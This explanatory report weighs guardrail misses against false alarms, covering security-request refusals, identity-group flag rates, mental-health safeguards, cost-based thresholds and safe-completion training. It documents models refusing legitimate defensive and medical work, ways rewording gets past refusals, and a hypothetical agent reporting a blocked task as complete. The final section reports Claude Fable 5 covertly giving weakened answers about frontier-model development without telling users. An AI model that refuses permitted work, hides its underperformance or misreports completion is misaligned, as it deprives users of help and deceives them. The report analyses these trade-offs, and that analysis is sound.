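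Another test in the paper suggests that the models react more to the subject of a request than to single words. Campbell and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. Given one refused and one answered request, a classifier that used only attack words and claims of authorization would rank the refused one higher 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt would do so 83% of the time. This fits poorly with Campbell's complaint in the blog post about "surface-level lexical cues". If he were right, defenders might solve much of the problem by removing a few trigger words, but they can't avoid asking about attacks.

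Telling the model the work was authorized didn't help either. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the "blue team" (the defenders) or similar signs of permission, and 11.6% of the rest. Rewriting the requests to remove those signs cut the rate to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, because a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, and the paper reports no second run of the unchanged prompts. Requests with both an attack word and a sign of permission had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, but the published rates imply there were only about ten of them.

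A user's claim to be doing defensive work deserves little weight, since anyone can type it. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers in recent breaches tricked models by presenting the work as defensive. But ignoring an unverified claim would leave the refusal rate unchanged. A model that refuses more often when users make the claim penalises honest defenders for explaining their work.

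Campbell and colleagues found no refusals for log analysis, yet Hugging Face's staff were refused while analysing logs. The way the study sorted requests probably explains the difference. Its program put each request into the first of eight categories whose keywords it matched, and log analysis came last. A request to analyse logs from a breach would have counted as incident response, and one that mentioned malware as malware analysis. This left mostly routine work under log analysis, rather than files full of an intruder's commands.

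### Flag rates by identity group

The claim about unequal burdens also applies to people whose identity is described in words also used for a forbidden topic. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran seven classifiers on 308,308 sentences from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Four were pretraining filters, which remove text before a model learns from it, and three were guardrail models (Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard).

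The three guardrails and four filters often disagreed. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard scored only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Among the filters, only Shutterstock, a list of sexual words, agreed much with the guardrails, with values from 0.25 to 0.50. The other three filters agreed weakly with all three guardrails.

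Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that a system made mistakes, because two systems with different trigger conditions can disagree about a sentence and both be correct under their own policies. For example, over two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags on sentences that no filter flagged concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters covers.

The Shutterstock list and the guardrails responded most to identity. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system flagged, by the group mentioned.

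| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Some regional differences were larger. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans and 6.5% of those mentioning Western Europeans. But the pattern doesn't hold for every group and system. Llama Guard flagged mentions of non-binary people about as often as mentions of men, and MD-Judge flagged them less often. Hatebase, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones.

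These percentages are far above what the systems would flag in ordinary text. Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated the identity rates only on sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The guardrails acted on between 1.5% and 4.2% of sentences that no filter had flagged. However, the paper's figures leave it unclear which sentences the identity rates cover. If every sentence had a flag from at least one of the four filters, their rates for any group should add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%.

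A higher flag rate proves that a system acts more often on text mentioning one group than on text mentioning another. It doesn't prove that the extra flags are false alarms, because the texts themselves may differ. For each group,

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a filter for sexual advertising has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate for every group. If 10% of the sentences about one group are such advertisements, the filter will flag 13.5% of all sentences about that group. If the share is 30% for another group, the filter will flag 30.5% of the sentences about them. The second flag rate is more than double the first, although the filter treats both groups identically. Two groups can also have equal flag rates but unequal false-alarm rates.

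This may partly explain the Central American result. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of those sentences, so nearly all of them contained a word from its sexual vocabulary. They could be health information or harmless uses of ambiguous words, but also advertisements repeated across many pages. Telling these apart would require labeling sentences from each group by hand, or changing only the group named in a sentence and checking whether the verdict changes.

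Two linguistics students labeled 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. These aren't straightforward false-alarm rates, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, so flags that every system shared are underrepresented. They also asked the students whether to remove the text from training data, after weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. Someone might keep a hateful sentence in a training set and still want a chatbot to block it. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46, and the paper doesn't break down their judgments by identity group.

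Some examples are easier to judge. One sentence explained how doctors examine warts. A filter flagged it as toxic, and Qwen3Guard labeled it "controversial", which the audit counts as unsafe. Another sentence, apparently from a review, described a drag queen based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. Automated systems flagged it, but the students would have kept it. These examples show that filters over-fire on medical and identity-related text, but the audit doesn't establish how much of the difference between groups this explains.

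### Interrupted conversations about mental health

Guardrails meant to protect people at risk of suicide can also hurt them by cutting off a conversation they depend on. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Shankar, Lim and Xu, 2026) reviews 27 studies of chatbots in mental healthcare. It reports that safeguards harmed users "by terminating therapeutic conversations at critical moments", citing *ChatGPT as therapy* (Collins, Lekkas and colleagues, 2025).

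Collins and colleagues analysed 1,594 Reddit posts by people who had used ChatGPT for their mental health, coding each post for 33 themes. Positive feelings and personal benefit were among the most common. Their abstract says that users also reported restrictions that could harm them or worsen their symptoms. That is broader than the review's wording, since a restriction could be a refusal, a warning or a change of subject as well as the end of a conversation. Because the posts are personal accounts from people who chose to write about ChatGPT, they are evidence that some users felt harmed, but they can't show how often safeguards harm people.

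For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for emotional support. Most said guardrails had disrupted the sense of safety they found there. Li, who was 18, described being rejected after showing strong emotion: "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people". Anna, 24, told a chatbot she was depressed and that a local crisis line hadn't helped her. It kept sending her back to professionals, and she had to argue with it before it would listen.

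Anna's case may not be over-firing. If the policy was to direct people in distress to professional help, the guardrail fired when its trigger was present. The harm came from a response that didn't account for what she had already tried, and a three-way score doesn't record that problem. A lifeline banner below the answer, like the one in ChatGPT Health, could have offered the same referral without interrupting her.

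The evidence on missed crises is much broader. Shankar and colleagues found guardrail misfiring in 4 of the 27 studies and inadequate crisis detection in 21. These are counts of studies that mention a problem, so they don't show that misses are five times as common as wrongful interruptions. Researchers may have looked for misses more often. Even so, the interviews don't support removing the safeguards, and Siddals and colleagues report that participants wanted better ones.

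The review also includes a study in which chatbots shut down a simulated conversation as the user became more suicidal, but 88% of the chatbots resumed when the user continued. Shankar and colleagues treat both resuming and ending a conversation at a critical moment as safety failures. Both judgments can be right if the person needs to reach human help before the chatbot withdraws, but they mean an evaluator can't score a shutdown without knowing what happened to the user next.

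### What repeated false alarms do to trust

One of the interviewees, A.D., began avoiding certain topics after a chatbot flagged one of his messages for no reason he could see. He said "it almost hurts more than it helps when it goes wrong". If someone seeking support censors themselves in this way, they could hide the signs of danger that a guardrail needs in order to act, so a false alarm could lead to a later miss.

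Warnings that people can dismiss carry a similar risk. In the earlier example of a guardrail with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 15% of activations were correct. Someone who saw ten randomly chosen warnings would have nearly a one-in-five chance of seeing no correct ones. If users responded by ignoring half of all warnings, including half of the correct ones, the guardrail would protect them in 45% of dangerous cases instead of 90%. Its measured recall would still be 90%, because recall doesn't measure whether users heed the warnings.

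Users can't ignore a hard block, but they can switch to another tool. Campbell claims that defenders "quietly work around the tools", which is plausible, although his data cover only single requests and answers, so they can't show what the students did next. Hugging Face did switch, at least for this job. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes its chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged during an attack. His business is built around open models, so he has a commercial interest in the complaint, but his staff's experience supports it. Once the work moved to a downloaded model, the original providers' guardrails could no longer prevent either error.

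None of these studies followed users over time, so the size of the effect on trust is unknown. A.D. is one person, and a company in the middle of a break-in isn't a typical customer.

### Whether a blocked user can rephrase or go elsewhere

The case for recall depends on blocked users usually being able to reword a request or try another tool. Rewording works best for a person who has time and can guess what caused the refusal. In one example from the competition, a student who wanted to train participants asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. Llama refused, but it gave a full answer after the researchers changed a few words about the purpose.

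But the rewritten request described the same program, and an attacker could have made the same change. If rewording reliably gets legitimate users past a guardrail, it will probably get many attackers past it too, and the guardrail will then offer little protection. Rewording also didn't always work, since removing signs of authorization left more than three-fifths of the refusals in place.

Time is short during an attack, and an autonomous agent may have nobody to step in when a filter wrongly blocks its request. Campbell and colleagues warn that a defensive agent could fail to get help, leave a system exposed and still report its task as complete, although their study didn't test agents. Developers could program an agent to try again or ask a person, but without such a fallback it can't reword the request as a user would.

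Switching to another model requires a good alternative and the means to run it. Hugging Face had both because hosting models is its business. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that most organisations couldn't switch models in the middle of a crisis, and that every refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand. He writes for Talos, the security research group at Cisco, which sells incident response services. He advises monitoring how often models refuse and preparing a fallback. The refusal rate is a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate for a security team whose requests are nearly all legitimate, but not for a public chatbot.

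Bianco also says that freely available models have mostly caught up with the guarded ones in reasoning. If so, a defender who switches loses little, but so does an attacker, which means the block prevents less harm. If the guarded model is much better, the block withholds more from both attackers and legitimate users. In either case, if the availability of other models makes false alarms matter less, it also makes the blocks less valuable.

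With verified access, defenders can get help without having to rephrase their requests or go elsewhere. After the break-in, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access through a program for trusted users, CNA reports. This access is most useful if it is set up before an emergency, and it suits companies better than an anonymous person looking for support at night.

When a pretraining filter removes text, nobody gets a chance to rephrase it. The writer of a web page about wart treatment isn't told that the filter dropped the page, and people who later use the model see no refusal they could challenge.

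## The case for weighing both errors by their cost

Decision analysts, and some companies that run guardrails, think which error is worse depends on the case. They would estimate how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do, find out how common real triggers are in the traffic, and choose the threshold with the least total harm. On this view, a swear-word filter and a filter for bomb-making questions can rightly have very different thresholds, even if the same model runs both.

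### How costs set the threshold

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. If the bank approves the payment, it earns 2% of the amount if the payment is honest and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. If the bank refuses, Elkan counts a $20 loss for annoying an honest customer and a $20 gain for stopping a fraudulent payment, since this may prevent more fraud. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment only if the chance of fraud is above about 23%, but the threshold for a $1,000 payment is about 4%, so it can be sensible to refuse a large payment that is 95% likely to be honest.

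The rule for a guardrail is simpler if correct decisions cost nothing. Let C_miss be the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Over a batch of messages,

total cost = silent × C_miss + over-fired × C_false

Now take one message, and let p be the probability that it should trigger the guardrail. If the guardrail acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

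(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) sets out the same derivation and credits the theory mainly to Elkan. The threshold is 50% if the two errors cost the same, and 10% if a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. Only the ratio matters, so the costs don't have to be in money. Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as alternatives.

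If correct activations also have a cost, such as a reviewer's time, C_miss is the cost of a miss minus the cost of a correct activation. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. An operator who counts a lost $1 sale as a cost of each false alarm and a $1 sale as a gain from each correct silence has counted the same dollar twice and will set the threshold too high.

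### Whether the probabilities are reliable

The formula works only with calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of messages given a 10% probability of being triggers are triggers. Hu tested six general-purpose language models as moderators and found all six overconfident. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the logarithm of the model's odds by a single number fitted to labelled examples, reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

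For Llama-3.1-8B, the most overconfident of the six, that number was 9. If the model gives a message a 1% chance of being harmful, the correction raises that to about 38%, so a guardrail with a 10% threshold would act on a message it would otherwise have passed. Hu reports that the correction changed no decisions, but those decisions used a 50% threshold, and temperature scaling never moves a probability across 50%.

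The 38% is still wrong for most real traffic because about half of Hu's test items are harmful. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability when the share of harmful items changes. If only 0.2% of real traffic is harmful, the formula divides the odds by 499. The 38% then becomes about 0.12%, so the guardrail should not fire. An operator who made only the first correction would give users many false alarms.

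Some guardrails produce scores too coarse for this. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes a 2026 test of a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The guard's scores were almost all at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false-alarm rate was held to 1%. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models used only 10 or 11 different values when asked to score emails without training examples. An operator who calculates an ideal threshold of 0.6% may find no score near it.

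Operators can avoid the formula by trying many thresholds on labelled cases and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. Ling and Sheng point out that this requires a correct ranking of the cases but not accurate probabilities. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reports results for both methods on IT support tickets. Thresholds chosen from data lowered the estimated cost for all four trained classifiers. With a fixed threshold calculated from the costs, seven setups using prompted language models deferred every ticket, which avoided routing errors but left nothing routed automatically.

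### What a stricter setting costs

In the earlier example, a guardrail with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate handled 100,000 messages, 200 of which should have triggered it. Suppose a stricter setting raises recall to 96% and the false-alarm rate to 3%. The guardrail now fires correctly on 192 messages instead of 180, wrongly stays silent on 8 instead of 20, and over-fires on 2,994 instead of 998.

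The stricter setting catches 12 more messages but raises 1,996 more false alarms, or about 166 for each extra catch. It is worth using only if a miss is more than about 166 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold formula gives the same answer. Of the 2,008 extra messages the guardrail acts on, 12 are real triggers, or 0.6%, and 0.6% is the threshold when a miss is 166 times as bad as a false alarm.

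At ten times the prevalence, 2,000 of the 100,000 messages should trigger the guardrail. The stricter setting then catches 120 more messages and raises 1,960 more false alarms, or about 16 for each extra catch. Ling and Sheng point out that, in general, doubling the prevalence has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss. The table shows how many false alarms a miss must equal in cost for each choice to have the lowest total cost.

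| Cheapest choice | At 0.2% prevalence | At 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the guardrail off | below 5.5 | below 0.54 |
| Original setting | 5.5 to 166 | 0.54 to 16 |
| Stricter setting | 166 to 12,101 | 16 to 1,188 |
| Act on every message | above 12,101 | above 1,188 |

Someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore choose the original setting in the first case and the stricter one in the second. Two operators who agree completely about the harm can both be right to use different settings.

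### Suicidal messages in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), which still relied on this data in September 2026, calculates that the first figure comes to more than 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million users.

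The choice of threshold depends on which of OpenAI's two percentages is used. If the invented guardrail judged single messages at 0.05% prevalence, the stricter setting would raise about 666 false alarms for each extra case it caught. If it judged each user's whole week at 0.15% prevalence, with the same error rates, it would raise about 222. The two percentages also differ in that only the one for messages includes implicit signs.

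OpenAI says ChatGPT handles about 18 billion messages a week, according to Gizmodo. At that volume, 0.05% is 9 million messages. The original setting would miss 900,000 of them and raise about 180 million false alarms. The stricter setting would miss 360,000 and raise about 540 million false alarms. The error rates behind these figures are invented, and a detector used at this scale would need a far lower false-alarm rate to be practical.

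OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. It also warns that its estimates may change materially, partly because the events are so rare that small differences in measurement have large effects on the numbers. If the true share of messages that should trigger the filter were half as large, each extra catch would come with about 1,333 false alarms instead of 666.

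### The weights hidden in F1

F1 looks neutral because its formula adds misses and false alarms without weighting either. But anyone who picks the setting with the highest F1 has still accepted a rate of exchange between them. The formula can be rewritten as

F1 = 2 × fired / (all activations + all true triggers)

Suppose a change of setting adds k false alarms for each extra catch. Each catch then adds 2 to the numerator of F1 and 1 + k to the denominator, so F1 rises only if 2 / (1 + k) is greater than the current F1, which means k must be below 2/F1 − 1.

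At the original setting F1 is 26.1%, so the limit is about 6.7 false alarms per extra catch. The stricter setting adds 166 per extra catch, and its F1 is only 11.3%. The limit also changes with the score. For a guardrail with an F1 of 94%, it is about 1.1. F1 therefore gives a miss more weight when a guardrail scores poorly than when it scores well, although the harm from a miss may be the same.

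F-beta lets an evaluator choose the weight openly:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × fired / ((1 + β²) × fired + β² × silent + over-fired)

With β = 1 this is F1, and with β = 2 it is the F2 score described earlier. Even F2 is higher for the original setting, at 45.5% compared with 24.1%, and β would have to be above 12 for the stricter setting to score higher. Stating β is more honest than leaving it at 1 by default, but readers still can't work out from β alone how many false alarms a miss is worth, because that also depends on the score.

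Medical researchers use a measure that includes the exchange rate directly. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain net benefit, which in this report's terms is

net benefit = (fired − over-fired × C_false / C_miss) / all cases

A doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces this way of weighing errors to Peirce, who also proposed subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall.

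If one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the original setting has a net benefit of about 160 per 100,000 messages and the stricter one about 132. If one miss is as bad as 500, the figures are 178 and 186. Net benefit always ranks the settings in the same order as total cost. Researchers usually plot it across a range of thresholds, next to the results for treating everybody and nobody.

Those two baselines matter more than they may seem to. Hu compares moderators by

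cost per message = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the prevalence and λ is the cost of a miss in false alarms. Hu concludes that OLMo-2-7B is preferable when at most 5% of content is harmful, because it has the lowest false-alarm rate of the six general-purpose models, 9.8%. It also misses 54.1% of harmful content. At 5% prevalence with equal costs, OLMo's cost per message is 0.12, but a filter that never acts costs only 0.05. By the time a miss is expensive enough for OLMo to beat doing nothing, at about 4.1 false alarms, Qwen2.5-32B is cheaper than OLMo. That last difference is small and could be chance, but Hu's comparison should have included switching the filter off.

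### Settings that customers choose

Slack, the workplace messaging service, lets administrators choose one of three content filter settings for its AI features. The "Default" setting is meant to block prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity. "Maximum" also covers profiling of employees, such as questions about their performance or protected characteristics. The "None" setting removes these filters but keeps Slack's other protections, including its checks on links. Slack says administrators may want to change the setting to comply with regulations, or to stop the filters from blocking legitimate uses such as searching for security information.

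Slack's settings give customers some control over the balance of errors, but customers can't set a threshold. Moving from Default to Maximum adds a forbidden topic but, as far as Slack's description shows, doesn't make the filter more sensitive to hate speech. A security team whose searches keep triggering the Default filters can avoid them only by choosing None, which also removes the hate speech filter. Slack's description gives no error rates, so an administrator would have to test the settings to compare the harm their errors cause.

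A company choosing a guardrail model can consult Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which gives each model's recall, the share of safe content it allows, and the delay it adds to a request. Artificial Analysis says a good benchmark should also measure cost, but it gives no prices. It ran the test in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guardrail models were among those compared, and says it carried out the analysis independently.

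The headline F1 weights its three datasets equally, although about 7% of ToxicChat prompts are toxic and 44% of XSTest prompts are unsafe. If the example's two settings were scored as separate models, the stricter one would have a higher F1 on XSTest (96% to 94%) but a lower F1 on ToxicChat (81% to 89%). A buyer would do better to apply the separate rates of missed triggers and false alarms to the share of unsafe prompts in their own traffic.

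Artificial Analysis advises companies to lean towards whichever error is less damaging for their product. It suggests a permissive guardrail for social platforms and creative tools, and a restrictive one for clinical tools and child safety. This is a reasonable first guess, but it leaves out prevalence, the share of content that is harmful. In the example, a miss could be 100 times as damaging as a false alarm and the more permissive setting would still do less damage overall.

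### Costs that fall on other people

Elkan's bank has good reason to weigh both errors, because it pays for the fraud it approves and loses customers it annoys by refusing legitimate transactions. A guardrail's operator may be hurt only by false alarms. *TWGuard* (2026), which covers a guardrail adapted to a local language setting, reports that false alarms in field use hurt the user experience and raised maintenance costs. These problems reach the operator quickly, but a miss may instead hurt a stranger whose account an attacker breaks into with the model's help.

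Suppose a miss costs the operator as much as 50 false alarms, but costs everyone affected as much as 500. At 0.2% prevalence, the operator will save money with the original setting even though the stricter one would be better overall. The bias can also run the other way, because an operator who fears a scandal after a miss, and never hears from most blocked users, will act on too many messages. Legal liability or compensation could bring the operator's costs closer to everyone's, but the formula can be used with either set of costs, and its result doesn't show which set was used.

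Adding up everyone's costs doesn't settle how those costs should be shared. The same total could come from one false alarm each for a thousand people or a thousand false alarms for one person, and false alarms tend to repeatedly affect the same groups. An operator who cares about this can limit the false-alarm rate for each group, but minimising total cost doesn't require that limit.

### Harms that are hard to price

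*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* states that in most applications, the benefit of a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown and impossible to measure. Vickers and colleagues reply that a prediction is useless to a doctor who has no idea how much risk would justify treatment. Their reply also applies to guardrails. Any guardrail that acts on some messages and ignores others already implies a relative weight for missed triggers and false alarms, whether or not anybody chose it.

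Setting a limit on false alarms still requires weighing the two errors against each other. Bista and colleagues built a system that lets an operator control how often legitimate emails trigger an intervention. With one of the classifiers they tested, and 2% of emails harmful, it removed 25 unnecessary reviews per 10,000 emails (95% confidence interval 10 to 43). That is a useful reduction, but somebody still has to choose the limit. In the 100,000-message example, an operator who chooses a 1% false-alarm rate when 3% is possible has decided that one more catch isn't worth 166 more false alarms.

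A rough range for the exchange rate is often enough. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test if it has the highest net benefit at every exchange rate a reasonable doctor might use. Someone who thinks a miss is between 20 and 100 times as bad as a false alarm can choose the original setting at 0.2% prevalence and the stricter one at 2% without picking an exact rate.

The cost of a miss is much harder to set for suicide because reasonable estimates may differ by a factor of thousands. Not every missed message leads to a death, so the cost depends on how likely the guardrail's response was to prevent the harm. The same issue arises with medical treatment. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that lowers the risk of a heart problem by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. A doctor should prescribe it only to patients with at least a 10% risk. If the drug lowered the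 risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. So even someone willing to put a price on a life would need to know how often a helpline message changes what a person does.

Some people will also object to adding the two kinds of error together. They may think that no number of slightly annoyed users can outweigh a preventable death, and a larger C_miss doesn't resolve that objection. Applied without limit, though, their principle would require blocking every message that had any chance of leading to a death. A more practical criticism is that each new false alarm may do more damage than the last if users learn to ignore warnings, in which case a fixed C_false will make the guardrail act too often.

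### Attackers who respond to the guardrail

Elkan's correction for a new prevalence assumes that only the share of harmful messages changes, and that the messages themselves look the same as before. That may be a fair assumption for people in distress, who aren't trying to beat a filter, but it is a bad one for attackers, who change their wording when a message fails.

Suppose 1,800 of the harmless messages in the example were instead attacks, reworded until they got past both settings. Prevalence would rise from 0.2% to 2%, so by the earlier table, the stricter setting would be better if a miss were worse than 16 false alarms. But the stricter setting would still catch only 12 more messages, and it would raise 1,960 more false alarms, or about 163 per extra catch. An operator who tightened the filter because attacks had become more common would annoy far more users without stopping the new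 attacks. The operator would need to measure recall again on those messages, and would probably need a better detector.

Counting misses by message is also misleading when an attacker tries repeatedly. If an attacker sends the same request in 100 wordings and ten get through, the cost formula counts ten misses and 90 catches, but the first miss did most of the damage and the catches prevented very little. For attacks like this, the operator should count campaigns or accounts instead of messages, which changes both the prevalence and the cost of a miss.

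## The case for replacing the on-or-off response

The cost formula weights every false alarm equally, but the harm from a false alarm depends on what the guardrail does when it acts. A user whose question goes to a slightly weaker model loses much less than a user who gets no answer. Some developers therefore think that much of the argument over misses and false alarms comes from systems that can only block or allow. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for OpenAI's models. It focuses mainly on dual-use requests, which could serve an honest or a harmful purpose. If a model can only answer in full or refuse, whoever writes the policy on virology questions must choose between turning away researchers and giving dangerous detail to anyone who hides their purpose.

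### What a gentler response costs

Developers have several alternatives to a block, and each changes what both kinds of user get.

| Response | Harmless user, wrongly flagged | Harmful user, correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Gets nothing | Gets nothing |
| Safe partial answer | Gets a general explanation | Gets the same explanation |
| Clarifying question | Spends a message explaining | Can lie about the purpose |
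| Warning | Reads a notice and carries on | Can ignore the notice |
| Human review | Waits while a stranger reads the message | Gets nothing if the reviewer judges correctly |
| Weaker model | Gets a less capable answer | Gets the same less capable answer |
| Verified access | Has to prove who they are | Gets nothing without passing the checks |

Warnings and clarifying questions work best when the user is the person at risk and has little reason to lie. Human review works only at low volume. In the running example, a reviewer would have to read 1,178 flagged messages to find the 180 that mattered.

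Most of these responses make a false alarm cheaper but also make a correct activation less protective. Suppose a wrongly blocked message costs 1 and a miss costs 100. A weaker model's answer costs a harmless user only 0.2, but it gives a harmful user some help, and that help costs 20. With 180 fired, 20 silent and 998 over-fired, a guardrail that blocks has a total cost of

20 × 100 + 998 × 1 = 2,998

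and a guardrail that sends every flagged message to the weaker model has a total cost of

20 × 100 + 180 × 20 + 998 × 0.2 ≈ 5,800

The gentler response does nearly twice as much harm overall, because the help it gives with 180 harmful requests outweighs the annoyance it spares users on 998 harmless ones. It would do less harm overall only if the weaker model's answer to a harmful request did less than about 4.4% of the harm of a miss.

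An operator can do better than either by matching the response to the risk. Under the same assumptions about how bad each outcome is, the best policy is to answer normally when the chance of harm is below 0.25%, use the weaker model between 0.25% and 3.8%, and block above that. With only allow and block, the threshold would be about 1%. Adding the weaker model therefore gives some answer to users between 1% and 3.8%, who would otherwise be blocked, but a worse answer to users between 0.25% and 1%, who would otherwise get the full one. Low-risk messages usually far outnumber the rest, so a guardrail with a milder response may rightly act on more harmless users than one that blocks.

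### OpenAI's safe completions

OpenAI's safe-completion training teaches the model itself to give partial answers, so it doesn't need a separate filter. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, such as o3, learned to judge from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this with a question about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. o3 gave a full answer with component values when the question was phrased as a technical calculation, but refused in one sentence when a request for the same information began with "Tell me how to light". GPT-5, which was trained with safe completion, withheld the figures even from the technical version. It referred the user to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

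The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each and learns to favour the kind that scores well. Under refusal training, the score depended on whether the model had refused when it should. Under the new method it is

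reward = helpfulness × safety

where both terms run from 0 to 1. An answer within the policy has a safety of 1, a severe violation has 0, and a minor violation falls in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer way to reach the same goal.

Multiplying helpfulness by safety gives a dangerous answer no reward, however useful it is, and gives a refusal with no useful content almost none, so the model does best by finding something safe to offer. But a dangerous answer and a completely useless refusal both get zero, so the reward doesn't reflect the view that a miss is worse. It also lets helpfulness offset a minor violation. An answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.6 gets 0.54, more than a fully safe answer with helpfulness 0.5. That is hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' stated aim of adhering strictly to the policy.

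OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to suit the method. Under the old policy, the model was supposed to refuse if a prompt sought instructions for wrongdoing. Now it must judge whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so it may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to do harm, even when the information is general.

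Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Another model graded their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained ones. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%.

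The safe-completion version gained the most in helpfulness on malicious prompts, where it scored more than one point higher on a four-point scale. Some gain there was almost guaranteed, because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. The gain is also weak evidence of fewer false alarms, because the people whom a model wrongly refuses are in the benign and dual-use groups. Yuan and colleagues describe the gains in those groups as small but significant.

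In the comparison of released models, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 is also a more capable model trained on different data, so the new method may not account for the whole difference. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This supports the claim that failures under the new method are milder, though the evidence comes from the company that built both models.

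*ALTSTEER* (2026) later took up part of the idea, with a method that leaves the boundary between refusing and answering where it is but steers the reply towards an explanation and safe alternatives. In principle, that would leave the number of false alarms unchanged and make each one less harmful.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its apps passed flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them, and told users when this happened. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". According to the system card, Anthropic's API still blocked flagged requests by default and gave a reason, and developers had to set up the fallback themselves.

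Anthropic expected the classifiers to trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. This average didn't reflect what biologists would see, because Anthropic had set Fable 5 to pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. IlSoftware.it, an Italian technology site, reported that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz had triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

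She was mainly reporting on another safeguard, which caused far more anger. When Fable 5 detected requests about developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure, it gave a deliberately weakened answer and didn't tell the user. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing models.

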